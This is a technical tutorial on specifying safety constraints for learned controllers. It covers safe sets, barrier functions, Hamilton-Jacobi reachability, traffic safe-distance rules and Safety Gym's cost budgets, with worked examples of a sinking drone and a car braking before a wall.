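# Specifying safety constraints for learned controllers when the effects of actions come later

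## What a safety constraint is, and why obeying it now is not enough

A learned controller is a program that steers a machine by a rule obtained from data, whereas older controllers follow a formula worked out by an engineer. A safety constraint is a limit that the machine must respect while it does its task, such as a minimum distance from other aircraft, a maximum speed, or a minimum altitude. Such limits are usually easy to state, but obeying them now doesn't ensure that the machine can obey them later. Machines have momentum, and their motors and brakes have limited force, so an action that breaks no limit now can still make a breach unavoidable a few seconds later. Control theorists have worked since the early 1970s on constraints that exclude those actions too. Their results are now useful for learned controllers, which are hard to inspect, so engineers who want a guarantee often have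 to get it from a part of the system that isn't learned.

### States, actions and learned policies

The usual mathematical picture advances in steps. At step k the machine is in a state x(k), a list of numbers such as positions and velocities. The controller picks an action u(k), for instance a motor torque, from those that the hardware permits. The next state follows from the equation

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)),

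which is also the starting point of Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on the field. The function f is the dynamics. The last term, w, is the disturbance: wind, a bump in the road, and also the error of the model, since nobody knows f exactly. An engineer can describe w by a bounded set of possible values and ask for safety against the worst of them, or by a probability distribution and ask for safety with high probability. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to each state, u = π(x).

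A toy example makes the later definitions easy to check by hand. A drone must stay at or above a floor altitude. Its state is its height above the floor, in whole metres, and its sinking speed, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres per second. Once a second the controller lowers the speed by one, keeps it, or raises it by one (never past 3), and the drone then drops by the new speed. It cannot climb, and for now there is no wind.

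In reinforcement learning, a designer chooses a reward that scores each step, and an algorithm adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, to raise the total reward expected over time. (Control papers often state the same problem with a cost to be minimized.) The algorithm has to explore by trying actions that differ from those of the current policy, because otherwise it cannot find out which changes would improve the result (Gros and Zanon, 2019, *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*). A crash during exploration does no damage in a simulator but may destroy a real machine. Engineers also have few ways to prove how the trained network will behave.

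### The constraint and the safe action set

A designer writes each stated rule as an inequality, h(x, u) ≤ 0, where x is the state and u is the action. Some rules involve only the state, such as a minimum distance. Others involve only the action, such as a motor's maximum torque, or both the state and the action. The pairs of states and actions that satisfy all the inequalities form the constraint set.

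*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a wingman flying in formation with a lead aircraft at the same altitude, where the two must stay at least 30 metres apart. In the form above, h is 30 minus the distance between them in metres. The state has eight numbers, two for the position and two for the velocity of each aircraft, but h uses only the four position numbers. A wingman just over 30 metres away and closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time therefore satisfies the rule, just as one flying level alongside does.

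To exclude the first of these wingmen, a designer needs the safe action set S(x), which contains the actions that, taken in state x, leave it possible to obey the rules at every later step. As Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, satisfying h(x, u) ≤ 0 at step k makes the system safe at that step, while choosing an action from S(x) makes it possible to guarantee safety from then on. A controller that chooses from S(x) at every step never violates h.

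Suppose the toy drone is 3 metres above the floor and sinking at 2 metres per second. Raising the speed to 3 brings it to height 0, which the constraint allows. But in the next second it can slow only to 2, so it ends up two metres below the floor. Keeping the speed at 2 brings it to height 1, from where it can slow to 1 and then to 0 without a breach. So although the constraint permits all three actions in the starting state, the safe action set contains only slowing down and keeping the speed.

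The rule about the floor, expressed by h, comes from the task and is the same for any drone. S depends on that rule and also on the drone's dynamics, the strength of its motors and the disturbances that may occur. Stronger motors enlarge S and a heavier payload may shrink it, but neither changes h. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which compares the safety methods of control engineering with those for generative AI, treats the delayed effect of present actions as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

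According to Gros and Zanon, an action u in state x belongs to S(x) if h(x, u) ≤ 0 and there is at least one policy for the later steps under which no state that could follow, given all possible disturbances, ever breaks a rule. Checking this directly would require a search over all policies and an infinite number of steps. S(x) can also have an awkward shape. For example, when a robot heads for a post, steering left and steering right may both be safe while the average of the two is not. Gros and colleagues therefore describe building S from h as difficult in general, and say that exact computation is possible in some applications and prohibitively hard in others.

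Training can help with this difficulty but does not remove it by itself. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for an emergency braking task. After 50 training steps, the policy drove the car into states that were still inside the constraint set but from which, under that policy, the car later left it. After 10,000 steps, the whole trajectory stayed inside. The training already used a constraint about the future, derived from a reachability computation, so the improvement is not evidence that a learner given only h would discover S.

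### Safe sets and the recursion that finds the largest one

Invariance reduces the search over infinitely many steps to a condition on a single step. A set C of states is controlled invariant if, for every state x in C, there is an allowed action u such that f(x, u, w) lies in C for every possible disturbance w. The action may depend on the state but not on the disturbance. If C also lies inside the constraint set, it is a safe set. A system that starts in a safe set can stay there forever, because each step ends in a state from which another allowed action keeps it in the set.

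The literature does not use these names consistently. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) use "safe set" for what this report calls the constraint set. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts every non-failure state as safe, and then has to add that some safe states inevitably lead to failure. Hobbs and colleagues reserve "safe set" for an invariant subset of the constraint set, which excludes those states.

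A machine can have many safe sets. For the toy drone, the states where it hovers at speed 0 at any permitted height form one, though not a useful one. The union of safe sets is also a safe set, because each state can keep the action that worked for it before. There is therefore a single largest safe set, as *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) notes. It contains all the others and is called the maximal safe set, or viability kernel. From any state outside it, no controller can guarantee that the rules will hold forever.

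A recursion computes it by working backwards from the rules:

K₀ = all states that break no rule

Kᵢ₊₁ = the states in Kᵢ from which some allowed action keeps the next state in Kᵢ for every possible disturbance

Each pass removes the states from which every action may lead outside the remaining set. When a pass removes nothing, the remaining set is the maximal safe set.

For the drone, K₀ contains every height from 0 upwards at every speed. The first pass removes three states: height 0 at speed 2, and heights 0 and 1 at speed 3. In each of them, even full braking takes the drone below the floor. Height 2 at speed 3 remains after this pass because braking leads to height 0 at speed 2, which was in K₀. The second pass removes it because the first pass removed that next state. A third pass changes nothing. The drone may therefore sink at speed 2 only from a height of at least 1 metre, and at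 speed 3 only from at least 3 metres.

The recursion never removes a state that belongs to a safe set. Any safe set K lies inside K₀ by definition. If K lies inside Kᵢ, then from each state in K some action keeps the next state in K, and therefore in Kᵢ, so the next pass removes nothing from K. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) uses this argument and adds that, with finitely many states, the recursion must end because every pass before the last removes at least one state.

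The recursion may leave no states at all. Suppose a gust can push the drone down by an extra metre in any second. Since the drone cannot climb, it may lose a metre each second even when it hovers, and each pass of the recursion removes another metre of altitude until no state is left. An empty result means that this machine cannot satisfy this rule against this disturbance, so one of the three has to change. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* relaxes the rule by requiring only that some policy keep the system out of failure for a chosen number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerated risk.

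The recursion dates from the early 1970s. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, solved the version with a fixed number of steps, as a game in which the controller and an adversary move in turn. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, extended it to unlimited time. When there are infinitely many states, the states that survive every pass of the recursion may include some that a controller can keep safe for any number of steps fixed in advance, but not forever. A compactness condition rules this out, and it holds, for example, when the sets of states and actions are finite. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin later built viability theory around the same question, with applications in biology and economics, and the term "viability kernel" comes from that theory. Blanchini (1999),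 *Set invariance in control*, surveys the subject and lists 178 references.

Computing time is the practical obstacle. A computer has to divide the state space into a grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For the wingman's eight numbers, a hundred values each would give 10¹⁶ cells. Stopping the recursion early is not a reliable solution, because, as *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets* (2022) points out, an unfinished set need not be invariant. For example, after one pass, the drone's set K₁ still contains height 2 at speed 3, from which every action leads out of K₁.

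The same paper describes an alternative, which is to grow a set from the inside. The designer starts with a small safe set and repeatedly adds the states from which some action leads into it. For the drone, the starting set is hovering. The first pass adds speed 1 at any height, the second adds speed 2 with at least 1 metre to spare, and the third adds speed 3 with at least 3 metres to spare. The set is safe at every stage, so the designer can stop at any time. Stopping early makes the method conservative, meaning that it forbids some safe states or actions.

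A safe set determines the safe action set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the latter as the actions for which every possible next state lies in the maximal safe set. Applying the same definition to a smaller safe set gives fewer actions but preserves the guarantee.

### Filters, backup policies and predicted plans

A safety filter sits between the learned policy and the machine. It checks each proposed action and changes any that would take the system out of the safe set. Oh and colleagues describe an ideal filter that leaves every action in the safe action set unchanged and replaces any other action with one from that set. Many filters choose the replacement closest to the proposed action. The filter does not depend on how the learned policy works, so engineers can retrain the policy without redoing the safety analysis,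 as long as the machine and its surroundings stay the same.

A backup policy is a separate controller that brings the system to a terminal set, which is a small safe set known in advance, such as a car at rest or a drone in hover. Kim and colleagues require the policy to bring the system there from the surrounding states within a fixed time, without breaking a rule on the way, and then keep it there. All the states from which the policy succeeds form a safe set, and allowing more time makes this set larger. This method also grows a safe set from the inside, but it uses one fixed controller instead of searching over all actions.

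Hobbs and colleagues describe a backup policy at work in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A backup policy can override a neural network in the same way.

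In model predictive control, the controller uses a model of the dynamics to plan a sequence of actions over a limited horizon, applies the first one, observes the new state and plans again. A plan that breaks no rule within its horizon can still end in a state where a breach is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues show this in their braking task with a predictive controller that looked five steps ahead, with no condition on where the plan had to end. By the fourth step the car was braking as hard as it could but could no longer avoid a breach. The standard remedy is to require each plan to end in a terminal set. If the model is exact, the controller can then always stay safe by following the rest of its last plan and remaining in the terminal set.

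### Five ways to state safety

A designer can define a safe set explicitly, by writing it down or computing it before the machine runs, or implicitly, by running a test online that only safe states pass. Schoellig and colleagues classify the main kinds of safety filter by this distinction. A cost budget differs from these filters because it limits violations on average but does not rule them out. A learned classifier differs in another way, because it gets its boundary between safe and unsafe from examples and is only as reliable as those examples.

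| How the designer states safety | What the controller must satisfy | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| A formula for the safe set | The next state satisfies an inequality that already allows for momentum and limited force | The dynamics and the limits of the hardware, well enough to work out the set in advance |
| A barrier condition | A function that is positive inside the safe set may not fall too fast in one step | A valid function of this kind, and a model of the next step |
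| A cost budget | The expected total cost of violations stays below a fixed number | How to score a violation, and how much total cost is tolerable |
| The existence of a backup plan | After the proposed action, a backup policy or a predicted plan can still reach the terminal set | A model good enough to predict with, a small terminal set, and a backup policy or a planner |
| A classifier learned from data | A trained function labels the outcome of the action as safe | Which examples count as failures, and enough of them to cover what the machine will meet |

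## A car approaching a wall: writing the safe set by hand

An engineer can work out the maximal safe set for a simple enough machine on paper, without running the recursion on a computer. One example is a car driving straight towards a wall. Its state consists of the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Every 0.1 seconds, a learned policy picks an acceleration u between −5 m/s² (full braking) and +3 m/s², which the car holds until the next decision. The car never reverses, so braking has no effect once it has stopped. The only stated rule is d ≥ 0.

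### The braking distance

A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from speed v needs v/5 seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it covers v²/10 metres. The safe set is therefore

d ≥ v²/10.

Full braking keeps the car in this set, since each metre it travels while braking shortens its remaining stopping distance by a metre. No larger safe set exists, because a car with less than v²/10 metres left hits the wall even under full braking. The required distance grows with the square of the speed, from 10 metres at 10 m/s to 40 metres at 20 m/s and 90 metres at 30 m/s.

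Suppose the car is 42 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, 2 metres more than it needs to stop, and the learned policy proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s². In the next 0.1 seconds the car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 metres, and its speed rises to 20.3 m/s. It now has 39.985 metres left and needs 20.3²/10 = 41.209 metres to stop, so a crash is certain. Even if the car now brakes fully, it reaches the wall about 3.4 seconds later, still moving at 3.5 m/s. Until then d is positive, so a monitor that checks only the stated rule raises no alarm for more than three seconds after the action that made the crash unavoidable.

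The same calculation with an unknown u gives the exact limit on the action. After one step the distance is 40 − 0.005u and the speed is 20 + 0.1u. The next state lies in the safe set if

40 − 0.005u ≥ (20 + 0.1u)²/10 = 40 + 0.4u + 0.001u²,

which simplifies to 0.405u + 0.001u² ≤ 0. Among the accelerations that the car can produce, this holds exactly when u ≤ 0. The safe action set in this state therefore runs from full braking to coasting. If the car does coast for one step, it arrives at 40 metres and 20 m/s, where full braking is the only safe action left.

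A delay shrinks the safe set. If the brakes take half a second to respond, a car at 20 m/s travels another 10 metres before it starts to slow. The condition becomes d ≥ 0.5v + v²/10, which requires 50 metres at 20 m/s, so the state with 42 metres is no longer safe.

### Control barrier functions

The limit u ≤ 0 applies to one state. A control barrier function is a tool for getting such a limit in every state from a single formula. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard account. The designer chooses a function B of the state that is zero or positive inside the set to be protected and negative outside it. The controller must then choose actions that satisfy

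dB/dt ≥ −α(B),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(B) = aB with a positive constant a. Far inside the set, B is large and may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all.

The requirement on the boundary dates from the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that, under a regularity condition, a set is invariant exactly when B does not decrease anywhere on its boundary. Extending the requirement to the interior lets a filter begin to correct the learned policy before the machine reaches the edge. If noise or a modelling error pushes the machine slightly outside, B is negative there, so the condition forces B to rise and brings the machine back.

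For many machines the action enters the dynamics linearly, as a force or a torque does. The barrier condition is then a single linear inequality in u, and finding the closest permitted action is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. Ames and colleagues also report a converse result. If some controller can keep a bounded, closed set invariant, the function that describes the set satisfies the barrier condition for some α, again under regularity conditions. The method therefore excludes no safe set of this kind, but it is hard to find a function B that describes one.

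### Why a barrier on distance alone fails

Setting B = d, the obvious choice for the rule d ≥ 0, gives a barrier condition that does not contain the action u. Distance falls at the rate v, so the condition is −v ≥ −ad, or v ≤ ad. While it holds, the filter accepts every action, including full acceleration. Once it fails, the filter cannot find an action that satisfies it, because no choice of u can change v or d instantly.

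This failure occurs because the acceleration affects the distance only through the speed. Control engineers express this with the relative degree, the number of times one has to differentiate a function before the action appears. The relative degree of d is two. Xiao and Belta (2019) show the same failure for a car that follows another at a minimum distance in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*.

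Their remedy, the high-order control barrier function, applies the barrier condition twice. The first application defines a new function,

ψ = dd/dt + a₁d = a₁d − v.

As long as ψ stays at or above zero, d cannot fall below zero. The second application treats ψ as a barrier of its own and requires dψ/dt + a₂ψ ≥ 0. Since dψ/dt = −a₁v − u, this gives

u ≤ a₁a₂d − (a₁ + a₂)v.

The condition now limits the action. Xiao and Belta prove that a controller that always satisfies it keeps d and ψ nonnegative if both start nonnegative. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) stresses the same restriction, that invariance holds only on the intersection of the nested sets. For the car, this intersection is the set of states with v ≤ a₁d.

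The designer still has to choose a₁ and a₂. For the same car at 42 metres and 20 m/s, setting a₁ = a₂ = 1 gives the condition u ≤ 42 − 40 = 2. The exact limit is 0, so a filter with these constants allows fatal actions. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for one step leaves 39.99 metres, but the car needs 40.804 metres to stop. If the car always took the largest u the condition allows, it would have to brake at 7.4 m/s² about 1.1 seconds later, and its brakes deliver only 5 m/s².

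With a₁ = a₂ = 0.5, the condition becomes u ≤ 10.5 − 20 = −9.5. The brakes cannot deliver this either, so the filter's quadratic program has no solution. Yet the car is still safe, because full braking would stop it 2 metres short of the wall.

Both failures occur because the condition doesn't include the braking limit. In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) use a common definition of these functions that allows the action to be any real number, however large. They write that, as in the example, larger constants make the condition less restrictive but more myopic, while smaller ones make it more cautious.

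Some constants do work. Within the protected set, where d ≥ v/a₁, the hardest braking the condition can require is a₁v. If the car never exceeds 20 m/s, a₁ = 0.25 keeps this within 5 m/s². The guarantee is then sound but quite conservative, because the protected set becomes d ≥ 4v, a four-second gap. The car has to stay 80 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, where 40 would be enough, and 40 metres away at 10 m/s, where 10 would be enough.

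Xiao and Belta deal with the conflict in a similar way, by multiplying each α by a small enough penalty. In their simulation, a car starts 100 metres behind a slower one and must keep a gap of at least 10 metres while braking at no more than 0.4 times the force of gravity. They compared several forms of α, with penalties adjusted to suit each, and found that the choice affected how much unnecessary distance the car kept. After 20 seconds, the car with a linear α was within a millimetre of the minimum gap, while the car with a quadratic α was still almost 13 metres further back than it needed to be, though both obeyed the rule throughout.

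Machines with more state variables have another problem, the main subject of the paper by Choi and colleagues. A barrier condition constrains only B and its derivatives, so a filter can enforce it while the remaining variables grow without bound. The car doesn't have this problem because both of its state variables, d and v, appear in the condition.

### A barrier built on the braking distance

A better solution for the car is to put the braking limit into the function itself:

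B = d − v²/10.

B is the distance that would remain after a full stop. Its derivative is −v − (v/5)u = −v(1 + u/5), in which the action appears after only one differentiation. Under full braking, with u = −5, the derivative is zero. The barrier condition dB/dt ≥ −aB therefore holds under full braking in every state with B ≥ 0, so the filter always has at least one action to choose from. Solving the condition for u gives

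u ≤ −5 + 5aB/v.

At 42 metres and 20 m/s, B is 2. With a = 10 the limit is u ≤ 0, the same as the exact limit derived above, and with a = 1 it is u ≤ −4.5. The constant a now determines how early the car starts to slow down. At 20 m/s, a filter with a = 10 prevents further acceleration once the car is within 42 metres of the wall, and a filter with a = 1 does so within 60 metres.

For a controller that decides in steps, the corresponding condition is that B keeps at least a fraction 1 − s of its value from one step to the next, with s between 0 and 1. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) use this form in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*. With s = 1 the filter only prevents the machine from leaving the safe set, and with smaller values it intervenes earlier and more smoothly. The paper also shows how to turn any convex safe set of a linear system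 into a barrier function, by measuring how much the set would have to shrink or stretch for its edge to pass through the current state. The filter took at most 28 microseconds per decision on an electric motor drive that needs one every 150 microseconds.

Engineers have used the braking distance in this way for adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down behind other cars. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) describes a barrier that starts from a minimum following distance proportional to speed, then adds the change in the gap while the car brakes fully to match the speed of the car ahead. Ames and colleagues give a general version, where B is the smallest margin during a fixed evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking.

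Xiao and Belta object that the braking distance is itself a complicated constraint. When air resistance and friction make the dynamics nonlinear, the designer may have to approximate it, and for machines with many state variables the conflict with the actuator limits is hard to resolve. A formula for the distance at which a quadrotor can still avoid a tree would involve its tilt, rotation and motor lag, so for such machines a computer has to find the function.

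### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a suitable function for general nonlinear dynamics with limited actions and disturbances. The designer supplies a margin ℓ(x) that is positive where the state satisfies the rule and negative where it violates it. For the car, ℓ = d. The method treats the future as a game in which the controller tries to keep the margin large and an opponent chooses the disturbance to make it small. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin along the resulting trajectory when both play as well as they can. If V(x) is positive, the controller can satisfy the rule under any disturbance within the bounds, and if it is negative, the worst disturbance leads to a violation.

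With time divided into steps, the computation runs backwards from the end of the horizon:

V(x, k) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w), k+1) }.

The margin at the end is simply ℓ(x). At each earlier step, the value is either the margin now or the best value that the controller can secure for the next state, whichever is smaller. This is the recursion for the maximal safe set, except that it stores a number for each state where the other stores only whether the state survives. In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, which Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use to build safety filters. In the form that applies to safety, it is

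min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w), ℓ(x) − V } = 0,

where ∇V is the gradient of V, so that ∇V · f is the rate at which the machine's motion changes V.

The car's formula, V = d − v²/10, satisfies this equation. With no disturbance, V changes at the rate −v(1 + u/5), which the controller can raise to at most zero, by braking fully. V does not depend explicitly on time, so the first term in the braces is zero. The second is v²/10, which is never negative, so the smaller of the two is zero and the equation holds. At 42 metres and 20 m/s, V equals 2, the distance in metres from the wall at which the car would stop under full braking.

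Suppose a disturbance, in this case a downhill slope, can reduce the car's braking by up to 1 m/s². In the worst case, it does so all the way to the wall, which leaves 4 m/s² and gives V = d − v²/8. The car at 42 metres and 20 m/s now has a value of −8, so it is no longer safe. A car outside this smaller set might still stop in time if the road is level, but nobody can guarantee it. A designer who assumes larger disturbances gets a stronger guarantee and a more conservative filter.

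The value function also gives a safe action for every state, the one that maximizes the rate of change of V. This action is usually extreme, such as full braking or full steering lock. Borquez and colleagues note that a filter that switches to it at the boundary makes the machine jerk back and forth. They therefore work out all the actions that preserve safety in a given state, so that the filter can pick one closer to the original controller's output.

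The usual way to solve the equation is to store V on a grid. With 100 grid points per dimension, the car's two state variables require 10⁴ cells, which a laptop handles easily. Ten state variables require 10²⁰ cells, and at eight bytes per cell the grid would take up 800 million terabytes. Wabersich and colleagues say the method is practical only with fewer than six state variables.

A filter with an accurate value function can still fail if it acts too late. Suppose it overrides the policy only when V has reached zero. For the car at 42 metres, V is 2, so the policy is allowed to accelerate, and by the next decision V is −1.224. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, tested such a filter on a simulated robot driving at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles, with a controller that ignored them. The grid for the robot's three state variables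 had about five million points. With decisions every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, only 5 to 11 of every 100 runs were free of collisions.

Borquez then added to the unsafe set every state from which the robot could enter it within one decision interval, assuming the worst possible action. This raised the number of safe runs to between 67 and 86 out of 100. The remaining collisions occurred because the value function was still based on the assumption that the controller could change its action at any instant. The test u ≤ 0 for the braking car avoids this problem because it follows from the car's exact motion over a full 0.1-second step.

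### Learning the function instead of storing it

To avoid the grid, researchers train a neural network to approximate the value function. One method, DeepReach, adjusts the network until it approximately satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at sampled states. Memory and training time then depend on how complicated the function is rather than on the number of grid cells. Borquez and colleagues used DeepReach for a simulated rocket landing with six state variables, and training took about two hours on one graphics card. Because a small network error near V = 0 can cause an unsafe state to be labeled safe, they also computed a bound on the error that holds with high confidence.

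A learned barrier function is also hard to use at run time. At each step, the filter has to find an action u that puts the next state f(x, u) in the safe set. If the barrier is a neural network and the dynamics are nonlinear, this search can be slow and may end at a poor solution. *State-Action Control Barrier Functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by learning a function Q(x, u) of the state and the action together. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where a Q-function estimates how good an action is in a given state. Here, Q(x, u) ≤ 0 means that the action keeps the next state in the safe set.

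The braking car has such a function in exact form. Let Q be the distance needed to stop after the action minus the distance then left:

Q = 0.001u² + (0.02v + 0.005)u + 0.1v + v²/10 − d.

For any fixed state, Q is a quadratic function of u. At 42 metres and 20 m/s it is 0.001u² + 0.405u, the expression that gave the limit u ≤ 0. He and colleagues use this quadratic form for machines where it is only approximately right. Neural networks compute the coefficients from the state, and the filter then solves a convex quadratic problem, in which every local solution is also the best one. The drawback is that the permitted actions always form a single convex region, so the robot heading for a post can be allowed to pass it on only one side.

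To protect against learning errors, He and colleagues require a margin. They start from a safe set in which every state has an action with a true Q value of −λ or lower, where λ is positive. The filter accepts an action when its learned value is at most −λ + Δ, where Δ is a bound on the error of the learned function. An acceptable action always exists, because an action with a true value of −λ or lower has a learned value of at most −λ + Δ. Any accepted action has a true value of at most −λ + 2Δ, which is zero or less as long as Δ is no more than half of λ. The guarantee therefore depends on the bound Δ holding over the whole region. A larger Δ also requires a larger λ and makes the filter more conservative. The braking car has no such margin on the edge of its maximal safe set, where full braking only just keeps it inside, so a designer would have to use a smaller set.

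He and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls, starting from 551 states close to the edge of the safe set. The filters substantially increased the share of safe runs for three controllers, and in the worst case worsened task performance by about 34%. With the margin, almost all runs stayed inside the safe set. The pendulum has only two state variables, which an ordinary grid can handle, and they leave large problems to future work. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method filters quickly than that it scales to many state variables.

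A safe set is also valid only under the conditions assumed in computing it. The formula d ≥ v²/10 assumes brakes and tyres that deliver 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 3, a car at 20 m/s needs 67 metres to stop, but the formula would still accept a distance of 42. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, train one network that takes such conditions as inputs. It receives the car's eight state variables, the shape of the track ahead, the friction between tyres and road, and the expected size of the disturbance. Their safety rule requires the car's centre of gravity to stay between the edges of the track.

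The simulations used a controller that drove too fast and left the track in every run without a filter. With the filter, the car had no violations on 11 tracks absent from the network's training data, for friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0. A network trained only for a coefficient of 0.92 failed in every run at 0.4 and 0.6. So the additional inputs matter, but only if the filter receives the right values. When the coefficient given to the filter was within about 0.1 of the true one, the car stayed on the track. At a true value of 0.92, an error of 0.2 led to violations in 40% of runs if the coefficient given was too low and in 43% if it was too high. An error of 0.3 in either direction led to violations in roughly 90% of runs.

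Pessimistic assumptions can also cause failures. Underestimating the brakes only makes a car stop too early in front of a wall. In a bend, though, a filter that assumes too little grip issues overcautious commands, and Sahin and colleagues found that these can themselves take the car off the track. On slippery roads, overestimating grip was more dangerous than underestimating it. With a true friction coefficient of 0.72, overestimating it by 0.2 caused violations in 73% of runs, compared with 17% for underestimating it by the same amount.

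They also installed the filter in a full-size electric car and asked a professional driver to try to leave the marked corridor. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time the car was moving, and the car stayed inside the corridor in every session, at speeds of up to 20.8 m/s. The tests were on dry pavement, and the assumed friction was off by no more than 0.12. They call their learned set uncertified because no proof bounds its error, so the evidence for it comes from the test drives and simulations.

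### A safe distance as a traffic rule

On a road, the obstacle ahead is usually another car, and its driver's actions are part of the problem. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules for this situation called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. The best-known rule is a minimum distance to the car in front, which extends the braking distance:

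d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2c),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and the front car. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and in the worst case it accelerates at the rate a until then. Afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most c. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance that the front car still travels before it stops.

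For the wall, v_f is zero. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and the limits used so far, a car at 20 m/s needs 10 + 0.375 + 46.225 = 56.6 metres to stop. This is more than the earlier 50 metres because the car may now accelerate during the response time.

When both cars drive at 20 m/s, the required gap depends heavily on c. If the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s², the gap must be 31.6 metres. If the designer assumes that it never brakes harder than 5 m/s², the gap shrinks to 16.6 metres. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² after all, in the worst case the rear car hits it about 2.3 seconds later at a relative speed of 11 m/s, even though the rear car has followed its rule exactly. If the front car hits an obstacle and stops dead, no assumption of this kind holds, and only the full 56.6 metres would be enough.

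The safety proof therefore depends on its assumptions. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as rules that, if followed, provably prevent collisions, and sets out which assumptions support which guarantees. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following the model's rule for driving in one lane do not collide, and that the rule is optimal in that setting. The proof carries over to program code generated from the model. The paper also derives monitors from the model that check during a simulation whether the cars still behave as the proof assumes. A real car needs a similar check, because the theorem does not apply if another driver brakes harder than c.

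The guarantee also covers only a car's own part in an accident. A car that keeps its distance cannot prevent another from hitting it from behind. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the claim is that there would be no accidents if all cars in traffic followed the rules. The rules are meant to separate assertive from aggressive driving, and the paper treats that line as dependent on what a particular society accepts. For example, a very large value of c protects against nearly every driver but produces gaps that other cars keep filling, while a small value lets traffic flow but leaves anyone behind a driver who brakes unusually hard less protected. Physics determines the formula once ρ, a, b and c are fixed, but a regulator or a manufacturer has to decide what behaviour one driver may reasonably expect from another.

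## Safety Gym: stating safety as a cost budget

The braking distance and the traffic rule both require an engineer to work out on paper how the machine moves, which is very hard for a four-legged robot running among moving obstacles. Reinforcement learning researchers therefore often state safety without a model of the machine. They assign a cost to each violation and require the expected total cost to stay below a budget. In November 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated test problems built around this idea.

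### Robots, hazards and a cost signal

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes 18 environments in which a robot does a task in a cluttered space. The three robots are Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs with three controls each. The task is to reach a goal, press a highlighted button or push a box to a goal. After each success the simulator picks a new target, so a good policy collects reward throughout the episode. Every combination of robot and task comes in a sparse and a crowded version.

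The clutter includes hazards, which are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through but should not enter. It also includes fragile objects called vases, fixed obstacles called pillars, and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator rearranges everything at the start of each episode so that a policy cannot succeed by memorizing a route.

At each step the robot receives a reward and a separate cost, which is 1 if it is doing something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25, so a policy may spend 2.5% of its time inside hazards. A robot heading for a hazard at full speed has a cost of 0 until it crosses the edge, so the cost describes the constraint set, not the safe set.

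### The constrained Markov decision process

The formal version of such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem as follows:

maximize J(π) = E[ Σ γᵏ R(x(k), u(k), x(k+1)) ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵏ C(x(k), u(k), x(k+1)) ] ≤ D.

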